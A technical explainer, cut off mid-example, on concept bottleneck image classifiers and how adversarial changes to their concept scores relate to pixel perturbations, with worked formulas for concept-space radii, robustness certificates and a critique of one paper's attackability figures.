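# Concept bottleneck models and how adversarial changes to concepts carry over to input pixels

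## How concept bottleneck models are built and what an adversarial perturbation is

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. A neural network first turns an input, usually an image, into scores for a fixed list of concepts that people can name, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". A second, much simpler function then computes a label from those scores alone. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it.

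Concept scores are a short, readable list of what drives a prediction, so an attacker can use them to identify what they might want to change. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) gives an example in which a hawk is labelled as a crane when the concept "curved beak" is replaced with "straight beak". Most attackers cannot edit the scores directly, so they must change the photograph's pixels to produce the scores they want. A concept change that looks tiny may need a large change in the pixels or hardly any, depending on the network that maps pixels to concepts.

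Take a photograph of a black bird that is either a crow or a raven. Write x for the image, h for the network that maps the image to concept scores, and c = h(x) for the resulting list of K scores, the concept layer. Write g for the function from concept scores to class scores. In most of these models g is linear, g(c) = Wc + b, so that each class has one weight per concept plus a constant, and the class with the highest total wins. With three concepts and invented numbers, g might look like this:

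| Class | Weight on black plumage | Weight on curved beak | Weight on large size | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Raven | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1.9 |

Suppose h gives the photograph 0.9 for black plumage, 0.4 for a curved beak and 0.3 for large size. The crow's total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.1 and the raven's is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.9 = 1.6, so the model outputs "crow".

A birder can do more with this output than with a bare label. The three scores and the weights account for the whole answer, so she can check them and may notice that the size score looks too low. If the bird is plainly large, she can change that score from 0.3 to 1, which changes the totals to 1.4 and 3.7 and the label to "raven". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pair of birds to show how such edits explain a prediction. Its example changes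 only the size of a black bird with a black beak, from medium to large, to see whether the crow becomes a raven.

### The recipe of 2020 and its three training schemes

The name and the usual recipe come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), but the idea is older. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which were less accurate than the later neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels. They proposed a simple way to add concepts to any such network. One layer is resized to have exactly K units, where K is the number of concepts, and a second training objective pushes each unit towards one human-supplied concept label. Training requires images with both class and concept labels, but at test time the model needs only the image.

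Training therefore involves two losses. The concept loss measures how far h(x) is from the true concepts, and the label loss measures how far g(h(x)) is from the true class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them.

Independent training fits the two functions separately. It trains h to predict the concept labels and g to predict the final label from the true concepts, so the label loss does not affect h. At test time, however, g takes the imperfect output of h as input, although it was trained only on true concepts.

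Sequential training fits h in the same way, then fits g to the scores that h produces. The label loss still cannot change the concepts, but g can adapt to the errors of h and use any pattern in the scores that happens to reveal the class.

Joint training minimises both at once, as the sum

label loss of g(h(x)) + λ × concept loss of h(x),

where λ is a positive number that the designer picks. Here the label loss does reach h. Whenever a slightly wrong "curved beak" score would help to separate two species, training is free to trade concept accuracy for label accuracy at a rate that λ sets. As λ shrinks towards zero the result approaches an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in it, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model.

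On bird photographs the differences look modest. Koh and colleagues report the following test errors, with λ = 0.01 for the joint model:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Same network without a concept loss | 17.5% | not applicable |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy and, on these averages, predicts the concepts just as well. But the averages don't show whether correcting a concept improves the final prediction. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, far lower than the λ = 1 they had settled on for that data. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the test error, because g had come to rely on information in the scores other than the concept values, which a radiologist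 could not correct. With well-trained models, replacing just two concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Later work finds a trade-off in the same direction. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as giving the closest match between scores and human meaning but the worst accuracy, and sequential training as the compromise. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the label loss on a model in which each concept score depends only on a small patch of the image. They trained the model on concepts alone, then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen scores. The classifier identified the correct species 43% of the time. Adding the label loss during training raised that to 55% but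 lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Much of the difficulty in measuring attacks on these models arises because, in the 2020 recipe, g does not always take inputs between 0 and 1. The last step inside h is usually a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z, called a logit, into that interval. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, g takes the logits. A logit of 2.2 corresponds to a score of 0.90 and a logit of 6 to a score of 0.998, so a change of 3.8 in the logit changes the score by less than 0.1. Any measurement of how far a concept moved therefore has to specify the scale. Using logits also complicates correction by hand, because no logit means exactly "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training. When they connected g to the sigmoid scores instead, corrections worked better, but the species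 error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### The bird photographs

Most experiments on these models, including most attacks, use the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB). *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species collected from Flickr, most of them roughly 500 by 500 pixels, with about 60 images for most species. Paid online workers marked a bounding box and 15 body parts on each image and answered 28 questions about it, such as the colour of the belly, which has 15 choices. Treating each possible answer as a yes-or-no item gives 312 binary attributes.

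The workers were not birders, and their answers are noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the answers for individual images with a majority vote by species. If more than half of the crow photographs carry the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. Most published work uses K = 112, though some attack studies use all 312 attributes.

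The vote gives every photograph of a species the same 112 answers, even when the tail or wing is out of sight, which matters to anyone reading concept scores as evidence. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the worker's answer for the individual image on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, or 84% when they kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite. A network can match the voted labels more often than that only by identifying the species and filling in its typical attributes. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reports that a simple classifier given the true voted labels identifies the species correctly every time. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues could fit to the answers for individual images reached 37.5% accuracy.

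That makes a concept accuracy of 96% or 97% on CUB less impressive than it sounds, and it changes what an attack on "curved beak" would have to alter. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their patch-based model on the voted labels, it scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the bird's head, which best identifies the species, so the pixels that control a wing score may not be on the wing.

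According to Caltech's page for the dataset, its test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most image networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues' bird network was also pretrained on ImageNet, so its measured accuracy may be slightly too high.

### Which designs keep the bottleneck closed

An attacker's calculations in the concept layer carry over to the pixels only if the label depends on the image through the concept scores alone. If image information can also reach the label by another path, called a side channel, a perturbation can change the label without changing any concept score. Researchers have modified the 2020 design in many ways, and the modified versions differ in whether they allow a side channel.

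The mildest alteration changes what g receives. In Koh and colleagues' soft models, g receives graded scores or logits, while a hard model first rounds each score to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. In both, the label depends on the image only through the concept layer, but a soft layer can carry more information. A person would read scores of 0.62 and 0.71 alike as "probably present", but g can use the difference as a hint about the species, which researchers call leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* how fitting g to probabilities improves the labels but corrupts the concepts, which makes correction by hand less effective. Rounding lowers accuracy, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that it does not always prevent leakage. With CUB's voted labels, 112 zeros and ones can still identify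 the species.

Attackers can also exploit leakage. Opsahl and Antun built an algorithm that alters an image until the predicted class changes, while avoiding changes that would switch a concept between present and absent. They ran it against a plain bottleneck model with no side channel, so the label can only have changed because the graded concept scores changed without crossing the threshold between present and absent. Someone reading the concepts as yes-or-no answers would have seen the same list before and after.

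A second group of designs avoids most of the expense of collecting concept labels by starting from an already trained network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze such a network and work with its embedding, the vector of numbers it computes for an image just before its final layer. For each concept they gather about 50 pairs of images with and without it, find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings, and use the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the concept's vector v. The concept score is ⟨embedding, v⟩ / ‖v‖², and multiplying it by v gives the embedding's projection onto that direction. A sparse linear function g, which puts zero weight on most concepts, then predicts the label from the scores.

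These scores are real numbers that can fall below 0 or above 1, but the label still depends on the image only through them. On CUB, the frozen network classified 61.2% of images correctly and its post-hoc bottleneck 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%.

A concept vector can also come from text. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures to embed images and matching text close together in one space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector for stripes without any labelled examples. The concept score is then essentially the dot product of the image embedding and the text embedding. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) puts several well-known systems in this family, including Label-free CBM and LaBo. Here too, the predicted label depends on the image only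 through the concept scores.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one linear layer produces the concept scores and another maps them to classes, the two multiply into one matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. Replacing the concepts with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law still gave more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 categories. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an even simpler test, which fixes the concept vectors in random directions and trains only g.

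In such models, the label still cannot change unless some concept score changes, so Tapli and colleagues overstate things a little when they describe the models as bypassing the bottleneck. The problem is that the scores no longer reliably measure the concepts they are named after. If there are at least as many independent concept vectors as there are numbers in the embedding, the concept layer is the embedding written in other coordinates, and a small change in the "curved-beak" score is a small change in the embedding with a misleading name. Distances in the concept layer still constrain the attacker, but they need not have anything to do with beaks.

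Concept embedding models do open a second path. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted to keep accuracy when the concept list leaves out things that matter for the task, and they gave each concept more room. From the image the network computes two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", each with m numbers. A shared scoring function turns the pair into a probability p, and the model mixes them:

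concept vector = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

The function g takes the mixed vectors as input, K × m numbers in all, while the person sees the K probabilities. Correcting a concept means setting its p to 1 or 0, so that the mixed vector equals one of the two original vectors. To make these corrections more effective, training randomly replaces some of the probabilities with the true concept values.

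The two vectors also depend on the image, so the label depends on more than the concept probabilities. A perturbation can change both vectors while p stays at 0.9. Saralajew and colleagues found that their concept embedding model named the right species 76.9% of the time, while a linear classifier that saw only its concept scores did so 69.7% of the time. With labels for individual images in place of the voted ones, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. When they blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random region, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Blurring is cruder than an adversarial perturbation, but it can already change the predicted species with little change in the concept's score, although a bottleneck is supposed to tie the two together.

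Hybrid models deliberately give information a second path to the label, around the named concepts. The simplest kind adds unsupervised units to the concept layer that stand for no named concept, and g takes them as input along with the rest. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to a model with hard concepts to carry information the concepts miss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear function from the embedding directly to the label to correct what the concepts got wrong, which brings their CIFAR-100 accuracy back up from 52.0% to 68.0%. Opsahl and Antun run a skip connection around the concept layer and either add its output to the layer's output or concatenate the two, because they care about learning from few images and not about interpretation.

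A direct path from image to label improves accuracy, but Koh and colleagues had already noted that it prevents clean correction of a single concept, because the path may also carry information about that concept. The same problem undermines a robustness guarantee based on the concept scores.

| Design | What g receives | Does the label depend on the image only through the concept scores? |
|---|---|---|
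| Soft scores or logits | K graded numbers | Yes |
| Hard concepts | K zeros and ones | Yes |
| Post-hoc bottleneck on a frozen network | K projections of the embedding | Yes |
| Scores from a vision-language model | K similarities to text | Yes |
| Concept embeddings | K vectors of m numbers | No, the vectors carry more than the scores |
| Hybrids with a side channel | Concept scores plus a direct path from the image | No |

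CBM-Suite, which Tapli and colleagues proposed in 2026, is an example of current practice. The designer writes any list of concepts in words. A vision-language model scores every training image against the list, and the scores are shifted and rescaled so that each concept has mean zero and standard deviation one. A small network with two linear layers and a ReLU between them (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) learns to reproduce those scores from the embedding of a separate image network. Without the ReLU, the layers would multiply out into a single matrix. The linear g is trained last, with a penalty that favours few concepts per class and an extra loss that brings its outputs closer to those of an unrestricted linear classifier. This is sequential training. Tapli and colleagues deliberately avoid a side channel, so the bottleneck is closed.

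*Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts candidate concepts from what a trained network already represents, has multimodal language models summarise and score them, and selects a set. It then rebuilds each image's embedding as a combination of a few concept vectors and trains a linear classifier on the result. The classifier receives only this reconstruction, so the label depends on the image through the concept coefficients. Neither design needs a person to label the concepts in each image, and neither limits scores to between 0 and 1, although the 2020 definitions suggest that range.

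### Images as vectors, and what counts as a small change

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Koh and colleagues' bird network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so each list has d = 268,203 values. Scaling each value to lie between 0 and 1 is convenient. A pixel perturbation δx is another list of the same length that is added to the image.

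Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. For a perturbation of four values, (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the Euclidean norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the maximum norm is 0.04. The two can differ greatly on a real image. Screens show each colour in 256 levels, so the smallest step a screen can show is 1/255, or about 0.004. Shifting every value of the bird image by one such step, which no viewer would notice, gives a maximum norm of 0.004 but a Euclidean norm of √268,203 / 255 ≈ 2.03. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2 concentrated on a dozen values would be a visible blotch.

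Attack studies often search for a harmful image only within a maximum-norm ball, the set of all images in which no value differs from the original by more than some ε. Opsahl and Antun's algorithm takes small steps that increase the classification error and clips the result back into the ball after each step.

Distances can be measured in the concept layer too. From here on, distances are Euclidean unless the text specifies otherwise. If the K concept scores lie between 0 and 1, every score vector lies in a K-dimensional unit cube, and no two vectors are more than √K apart, or about 10.6 for the usual 112 concepts. Two bird species whose voted labels differ in 16 attributes are exactly 4 apart. If the concept layer uses logits instead, these distances have no upper limit.

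An adversarial example is an input x + δx that lies within some small distance of a correctly classified input x but gets a different label. Sridhar traces the study of adversarial examples to papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked on ordinary networks with no concept layer. For concept bottleneck models, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes perturbations of the input, which can target either the label or the concepts, from perturbations made directly in the concept layer, which target the label. An attacker might want to remove "irregular border" from a skin-lesion classifier's explanation without changing the diagnosis, or to change the diagnosis while keeping the explanation plausible.

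An attacker with white-box access has the network's structure and weights, and so can compute gradients, which show whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise or lower any output. An attacker without this access can only submit images and observe the outputs. Worst-case guarantees have to assume white-box access, because a guarantee that holds only while the weights stay secret is of little use for a model that others can download.

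The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. There is one among images and another in the concept layer, and the second is far easier to describe when g is linear. For the crow and the raven, subtracting one row of weights from the other gives a raven-minus-crow score of

3 × beak + 4 × size − 2.9,

since black plumage counts equally for both and drops out. The boundary is the flat surface where this is zero. The photograph, with beak 0.4 and size 0.3, gives 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.9 = −0.5, so it lies on the crow's side.

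The margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of the runner-up, here 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. A large margin does not make a prediction safe, because the margin does not measure distance to the boundary. Multiplying every weight and constant in the table by ten raises the margin to 5 but leaves the boundary in place, so the bird is exactly as close to being classified as a raven. For an attacker, the relevant quantity is how far the concept scores must move. Raising the size score alone from 0.3 to 0.425 is enough for a tie (1.2 + 1.7 = 2.9), a concept perturbation of length 0.125. Changing the beak and size scores together produces a tie with a shorter perturbation.

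What that movement costs in pixels depends on how strongly h reacts to its input, and the Lipschitz constant L puts a single number on this. It is the smallest number for which

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. The output never moves more than L times as far as the input. The function that sends two numbers (a, b) to (3a, b) triples any change in the first and leaves the second alone, so its constant is 3, because the definition takes the worst direction. The sigmoid is nowhere steeper than 1/4, so squeezing logits into scores makes the constant at least four times smaller. A model whose logits have L = 8 has scores with L of at most 2, with no change in how easy it is to fool.

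A hard model rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1. Two nearly identical images can fall on either side of the 0.5 threshold, so a rounded concept can change by 1 however close the images are, and no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. The analysis therefore has to use the scores before rounding.

Sridhar assumes that h has some finite L, so moving the concepts by r requires moving the pixels by at least r/L. With L = 5, changing the crow's size score by 0.125 requires a pixel perturbation of Euclidean length at least 0.025, about one eightieth of the length of the invisible one-step shift of the whole image, which is 2.03. To guarantee that no perturbation of length 2.03 could change the size score by 0.125, L would have to be below 0.125 / 2.03, or roughly 0.06.

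## The smallest concept change that flips the label

To use the bound r/L, we need r, the smallest distance the concept scores must move to change the label. When g is linear, a short formula gives r exactly.

To derive the smallest concept change that flips the label, suppose an attacker can set the concept scores to any values without changing the image. People who correct scores by hand already have this access, although *Measuring What Matters* (2026) allows a budget that limits how many scores they may change. How much the pixels must change to produce the same scores is a separate question, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) stresses for a related family of classifiers.

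### The formula for a linear g

Let y be the predicted class and t any other class. The lead of y over t is

m_t = (w_y − w_t)·c + b_y − b_t,

where w_y is the row of W for class y, b_y is its constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A concept perturbation δc changes this lead by (w_y − w_t)·δc. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so a perturbation that wipes out the whole lead must have length at least

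m_t / ‖w_y − w_t‖.

The perturbation that achieves this minimum points straight against w_y − w_t:

δc = −m_t (w_y − w_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖².

It produces a tie, and the slightest further step in the same direction changes the label.

Suppose a model has two concepts and two classes, A and B, with w_A − w_B = (3, 4) and b_A − b_B = −2.5. If h gives the concept scores (0.7, 0.6), A leads by 2.1 + 2.4 − 2.5 = 2.0. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2.0 / 5 = 0.4. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is −2.0/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). It moves the scores to (0.46, 0.28), where the two classes tie because 1.38 + 1.12 − 2.5 = 0. Reaching the boundary by lowering only one score would take a change of 0.5 for the second or 0.67 for the first.

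For the crow photograph, the formula gives a smallest change of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The attacker raises the beak score from 0.40 to 0.46 and the size score from 0.30 to 0.38. Changing the size score alone would take a larger change, 0.125. Few people reading the new scores would think they described a different bird.

With more than two classes, the same calculation runs once for every t, and the concept radius is the smallest result:

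ρ = min over t ≠ y of m_t / ‖w_y − w_t‖.

No third class k can already have overtaken y at the nearest tie, because the straight line to that tie would then have crossed the boundary between k and y earlier, and k would have been the nearest class. The nearest class is not always the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by 0.5 with a weight difference of length 1 is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of length 10 is 0.2 away.

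*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave this formula for linear classifiers with any kind of input. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved a more general guarantee and showed that it gives the exact distance in the linear case.

The usual certificate for networks is looser. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, divide the winning class's lead by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores. For the crow and raven weights that constant is about 4.13, so the certificate is 0.085 against a true radius of 0.1. It is smaller because it counts weight that the two classes share, such as the 2 that each puts on black plumage, which cancels in the exact formula. Brau and colleagues also point out that an easily computed certificate can still be tiny,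 and that it guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a bird that the model calls a crow with a large ρ may still be a raven.

### Other ways to measure the change

Under Euclidean distance, an attacker does better by spreading the change over many concepts. If 312 concepts all mattered equally, a perturbation of length 0.46 would move each score by only 0.026. The smallest change depends on the distance measure, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend the formula to other measures. In the two-concept example, if size is the largest change to any one score, the smallest attack lowers both scores by 2.0 / (3 + 4) = 0.29. If size is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest attack lowers only the second score, which has the larger weight, by 0.5.

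Research on counterfactual explanations solves nearly the same problem. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input that a classifier would label differently. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) searches for the concept changes that would correct a misclassified image. These changes should also involve few concepts and should not add a concept that the image already shows, but an attacker can ignore both conditions.

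Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, count flipped concepts instead of measuring distance. They use an image generator with its own concept layer, switch some of its concepts between present and absent, and give the resulting image to the classifier. To certify a prediction, they flip each concept at random with a fixed probability, such as 0.1, repeat this many times, and take the most common label. They then use the votes to compute, at a chosen confidence level, how many concepts can be flipped without changing that label.

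Counting flips suits hard models, whose concept scores are 0 or 1 and so cannot move by 0.24. With a linear g and two classes, the fewest flips needed to change the label are easy to find, because each useful flip reduces the leading class's margin by the difference in that concept's weights between the classes. If both concepts in the example are present, A leads by 4.5. Flipping the concept with the larger weight difference reduces the lead by only 4, so both must flip.

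For soft scores, Zhang and colleagues' own bird experiment, with 15 concepts, supports measuring distance rather than counting flips. Label changes were more consistently related to how far the classifier's concept layer moved than to how many concepts flipped. Flipping a concept that g hardly uses has little effect on the label.

### The quadratic program and its two shortcuts

Sridhar starts from an attacker who wants a particular wrong label t, which must then beat every other class and not just y. The attacker looks for the δc that minimises ‖δc‖² subject to

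(w_t − w_k)·δc ≥ β_k + ε for every class k ≠ t.

Here β_k is the lead of class k over t before the attack, which is negative if t is already ahead of k, and ε is a small positive number that ensures t wins rather than ties. This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared length under linear constraints. Standard solvers find the exact answer, but Sridhar uses two formulas instead.

The single-constraint solution requires only that t beat the original class y. It is the formula for a linear g with ε added to y's lead over t, and the computation it needs grows only linearly with the number of concepts. The perturbation may make a third class win, so that the label changes but not to t. The smallest result over all t is still ρ, apart from the small allowance for ε.

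The pseudoinverse solution stacks all the constraints into one system, Aδc ≥ q, with a row w_t − w_k in A and an entry β_k + ε in q for each class k. It returns A†q, where A† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A. If any δc satisfies Aδc = q exactly, A†q is the shortest one. Sridhar's algorithm returns this solution by default, under the name "Optimal Concept-Space Attack".

The pseudoinverse solution need not be optimal, because it replaces every inequality constraint with an equality. If we add a class C to the two-concept example, with w_B − w_C = (4, −3) and b_B − b_C = 0.5, then B leads C by 1.5 at the scores (0.7, 0.6). The smallest change that produced the label B without C, (−0.24, −0.32), leaves that lead at 1.5, so it is still the smallest, with length 0.4. With ε set to zero, the pseudoinverse gives (−0.48, −0.14), which has length 0.5. This change is longer because it also raises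 C to a tie with B, which the attacker doesn't need. If B had led C by 3, the pseudoinverse change would have had length 0.72, so a less plausible third class makes the attack look harder.

When ε is zero, the equalities require all the classes to tie, whichever one is the target. The pseudoinverse then returns the same perturbation for every t, so taking the minimum over targets has no effect. Sridhar's experiment has 15 species and 312 concepts, which gives 14 equations in 312 unknowns. Concept scores that make all 15 species tie therefore normally exist, so the perturbation does change the label and its length is an upper limit on ρ. With all 200 species and 112 concepts, there would be 199 equations in 112 unknowns. The pseudoinverse would then return a least-squares solution, which may not produce the label t.

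Sridhar turns the radius into an attackability score,

attackability = 1 / (ρ + 10⁻⁸),

where the tiny constant only prevents division by zero. The two-concept example scores 2.5 with the correct radius and 2.0 with the pseudoinverse's. Averaged over a dataset, the score depends mostly on the images nearest a boundary. Two images with radii of 0.1 and 1.9 have a mean radius of 1.0, but their attackabilities of 10 and 0.53 average about 5.3, the score of a single image with radius 0.19.

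Sridhar reports an average attackability of 2.196 and a perturbation norm of 0.46, about 1 / 2.196, for an undefended bird model. The same relation holds in every row of the results with enough digits to check. The reported norm therefore appears to be the reciprocal of the average attackability. That would make it the harmonic mean of the radii, which is never larger than their ordinary mean.

Sridhar also takes y to be the true class, although this model classifies only 72.2% of images correctly. For a misclassified image, the formula gives a positive distance even though no attack is needed, so an average that includes such images is hard to interpret. Using the predicted class as y avoids this problem.

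### When g is not linear

Koh and colleagues used a linear g for the birds but a three-layer network for the knee x-rays, where a linear g made correcting concepts by hand less effective. When g is nonlinear, Sridhar approximates it as linear near c by replacing each class's row of weights with the gradient of that class's score at c, which is the score's rate of change with respect to each concept. The estimated radius is then the lead divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients.

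This estimate can be larger or smaller than the true radius, although Sridhar describes it as a conservative lower bound. Suppose that A's lead is 2 and its gradient has length 5, as in the two-concept example, so the linear estimate is again 0.4. If the lead after a step of length s in the steepest direction is 2 − 5s − 2s², it reaches zero at s = 0.351, before the estimate. If it is 2 − 5s + 2s², it reaches zero only at s = 0.5. Sridhar reports that attacks computed this way worked on nonlinear classifiers more than 85% of the time. They are therefore useful as attacks, but the estimate can't serve as a certificate because a certificate must always hold.

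A valid guarantee needs to know how much the gradient can change nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest gradient length anywhere within some distance R of the starting point, divide the lead by it, and keep the smaller of that result and R. They then choose the R that gives the best guarantee. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, instead use a number M that limits how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance. Writing m for the lead and G for the gradient length at the starting point, they obtain limits on both sides:

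lower limit = (−G + √(G² + 2Mm)) / M,

upper limit = (G − √(G² − 2Mm)) / M.

With m = 2, G = 5 and M = 4, the radius lies between 0.351 and 0.5, the two values from the curved examples. Hein and Andriushchenko's method, using only the fact that the gradient length is at most 5 + 4R within distance R, guarantees a radius of at least 0.319. If M exceeds 6.25 with the same m and G, there is no upper limit, because the lead may stop falling before it reaches zero.

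Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, also bound the curvature. Under checkable conditions, their method finds the closest boundary point and proves that it is the closest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, this worked for 44% of the images with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four.

Without a curvature bound, an attacker can still use the DeepFool algorithm, which linearises the classifier, moves to the estimated boundary and repeats from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the resulting perturbations were very small in practice. The method does not guarantee the smallest one, so the size of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on ρ.

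### What the range from 0 to 1 rules out

Sridhar's program does not require the new scores to stay between 0 and 1. If an image has the scores (1, 0) in the two-concept example, A leads by 0.5 and the formula gives a radius of 0.1, with the change (−0.06, −0.08). That would make the second score −0.08, which no sigmoid can output. The smallest change that keeps both scores between 0 and 1 lowers the first by 0.167 and leaves the second alone.

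Hein and Andriushchenko solved the same problem for pixel values, which also lie between 0 and 1. Their method moves the values along the usual direction, holds any that reach 0 or 1, and continues with the others until the predicted class loses its lead. It also detects when no permitted change is enough. The unrestricted formula still gives a valid lower bound on the change needed to flip the label, but the bound can be too low, and it can be finite even when no permitted scores produce the other class.

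The range also limits how large ρ can be. Take two images with different predicted labels. Every point closer than ρ to the first image's scores has the first label, and every point within the second image's radius has the second label. The two balls therefore cannot overlap, and the two radii add up to no more than the distance between the two score vectors. That distance is at most √K, so

ρ₁ + ρ₂ ≤ √K.

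For K = 312, no single radius can exceed 17.7 as long as the model predicts at least two different labels on the dataset.

The mean has a tighter limit. If we sort the images by predicted label and match each one with the image half the list further on, wrapping round at the end, every match joins two different labels as long as no label holds more than half the images. The two radii in each match then sum to at most 17.7. Each image appears in two matches, so the mean radius is at most about 8.8, and the harmonic mean cannot exceed this either. Sridhar's undefended model, at 0.46, is far below the limit. With regularised training built on the same formula, the reported figure rises above 4,000, which is impossible for an average of concept radii if the model still predicts more than one species.

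The √K limit does not apply to logits or to any other scores without a fixed range.

Even when concept scores stay between 0 and 1, the distances between species usually limit the radius to less than √K. Two species whose voted labels differ in 16 attributes are 4 apart, so their radii sum to at most 4 for any g. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves conversely that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every point correctly and keeps that label within distance r. When each species has a single vector of voted labels p_y, a linear g is enough. Setting w_y = 2p_y and b_y = −‖p_y‖² makes the model choose the species with the nearest vector. At p_y the lead over species t is then ‖p_y − p_t‖², and the weight difference has length 2‖p_y − p_t‖, so the radius is exactly half the distance to the nearest other species. These radii are measured at the voted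 labels, and a photograph will have a smaller radius if its scores from h fall between two species.

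## Tracing a concept change back to the pixels

Sridhar's attack algorithm returns changes to concept scores, not an image. An attacker who can edit only the input image still has to find a pixel perturbation δx that makes h produce the new scores. There may be many such perturbations, or none.

For small perturbations this is a problem in linear algebra. The Jacobian J of h at an image has one row per concept and one column per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which that concept's score changes with that pixel. A small δx changes the scores by

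δc ≈ J δx.

For a bird network with 112 concepts and 268,203 pixel values, J has far more columns than rows. If no row of J is a weighted sum of the others, J has full row rank, and every small δc has infinitely many solutions. They differ only by pixel changes that leave all the scores where they were, and such changes fill 268,091 of the 268,203 dimensions. The shortest solution is

δx = J†δc, with J† = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹,

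where J† is the pseudoinverse and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. This δx is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so it is perpendicular to every pixel change that leaves the scores alone. Adding any of those changes can only make it longer.

Its length depends on the direction of δc as well as its size. The singular values of J say how strongly J stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. With σ_max the largest and σ_min the smallest of the K values,

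‖δc‖ / σ_max ≤ ‖δx‖ ≤ ‖δc‖ / σ_min.

Since σ_max at any one image is at most L, the left-hand side is never smaller than the bound r/L.

Sridhar assumes a full-rank Jacobian in one theorem and describes the assumption as local invertibility. But h can't be invertible when there are more pixels than concepts, because many nearby images then share the same scores. Full row rank guarantees only that some pixel perturbation produces each small concept change. It doesn't limit how large that perturbation must be, since σ_min can be tiny.

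### The best attack differs between concepts and pixels

Suppose the two-concept example comes from an image with just two pixel values and the map

h(x) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂).

The second concept responds one-tenth as strongly as the first, so the scores (0.7, 0.6) come from the image (0.7, 6). The value 6 is outside the valid pixel range, but we ignore that range for now to keep the arithmetic simple. The singular values of J are 1 and 0.1.

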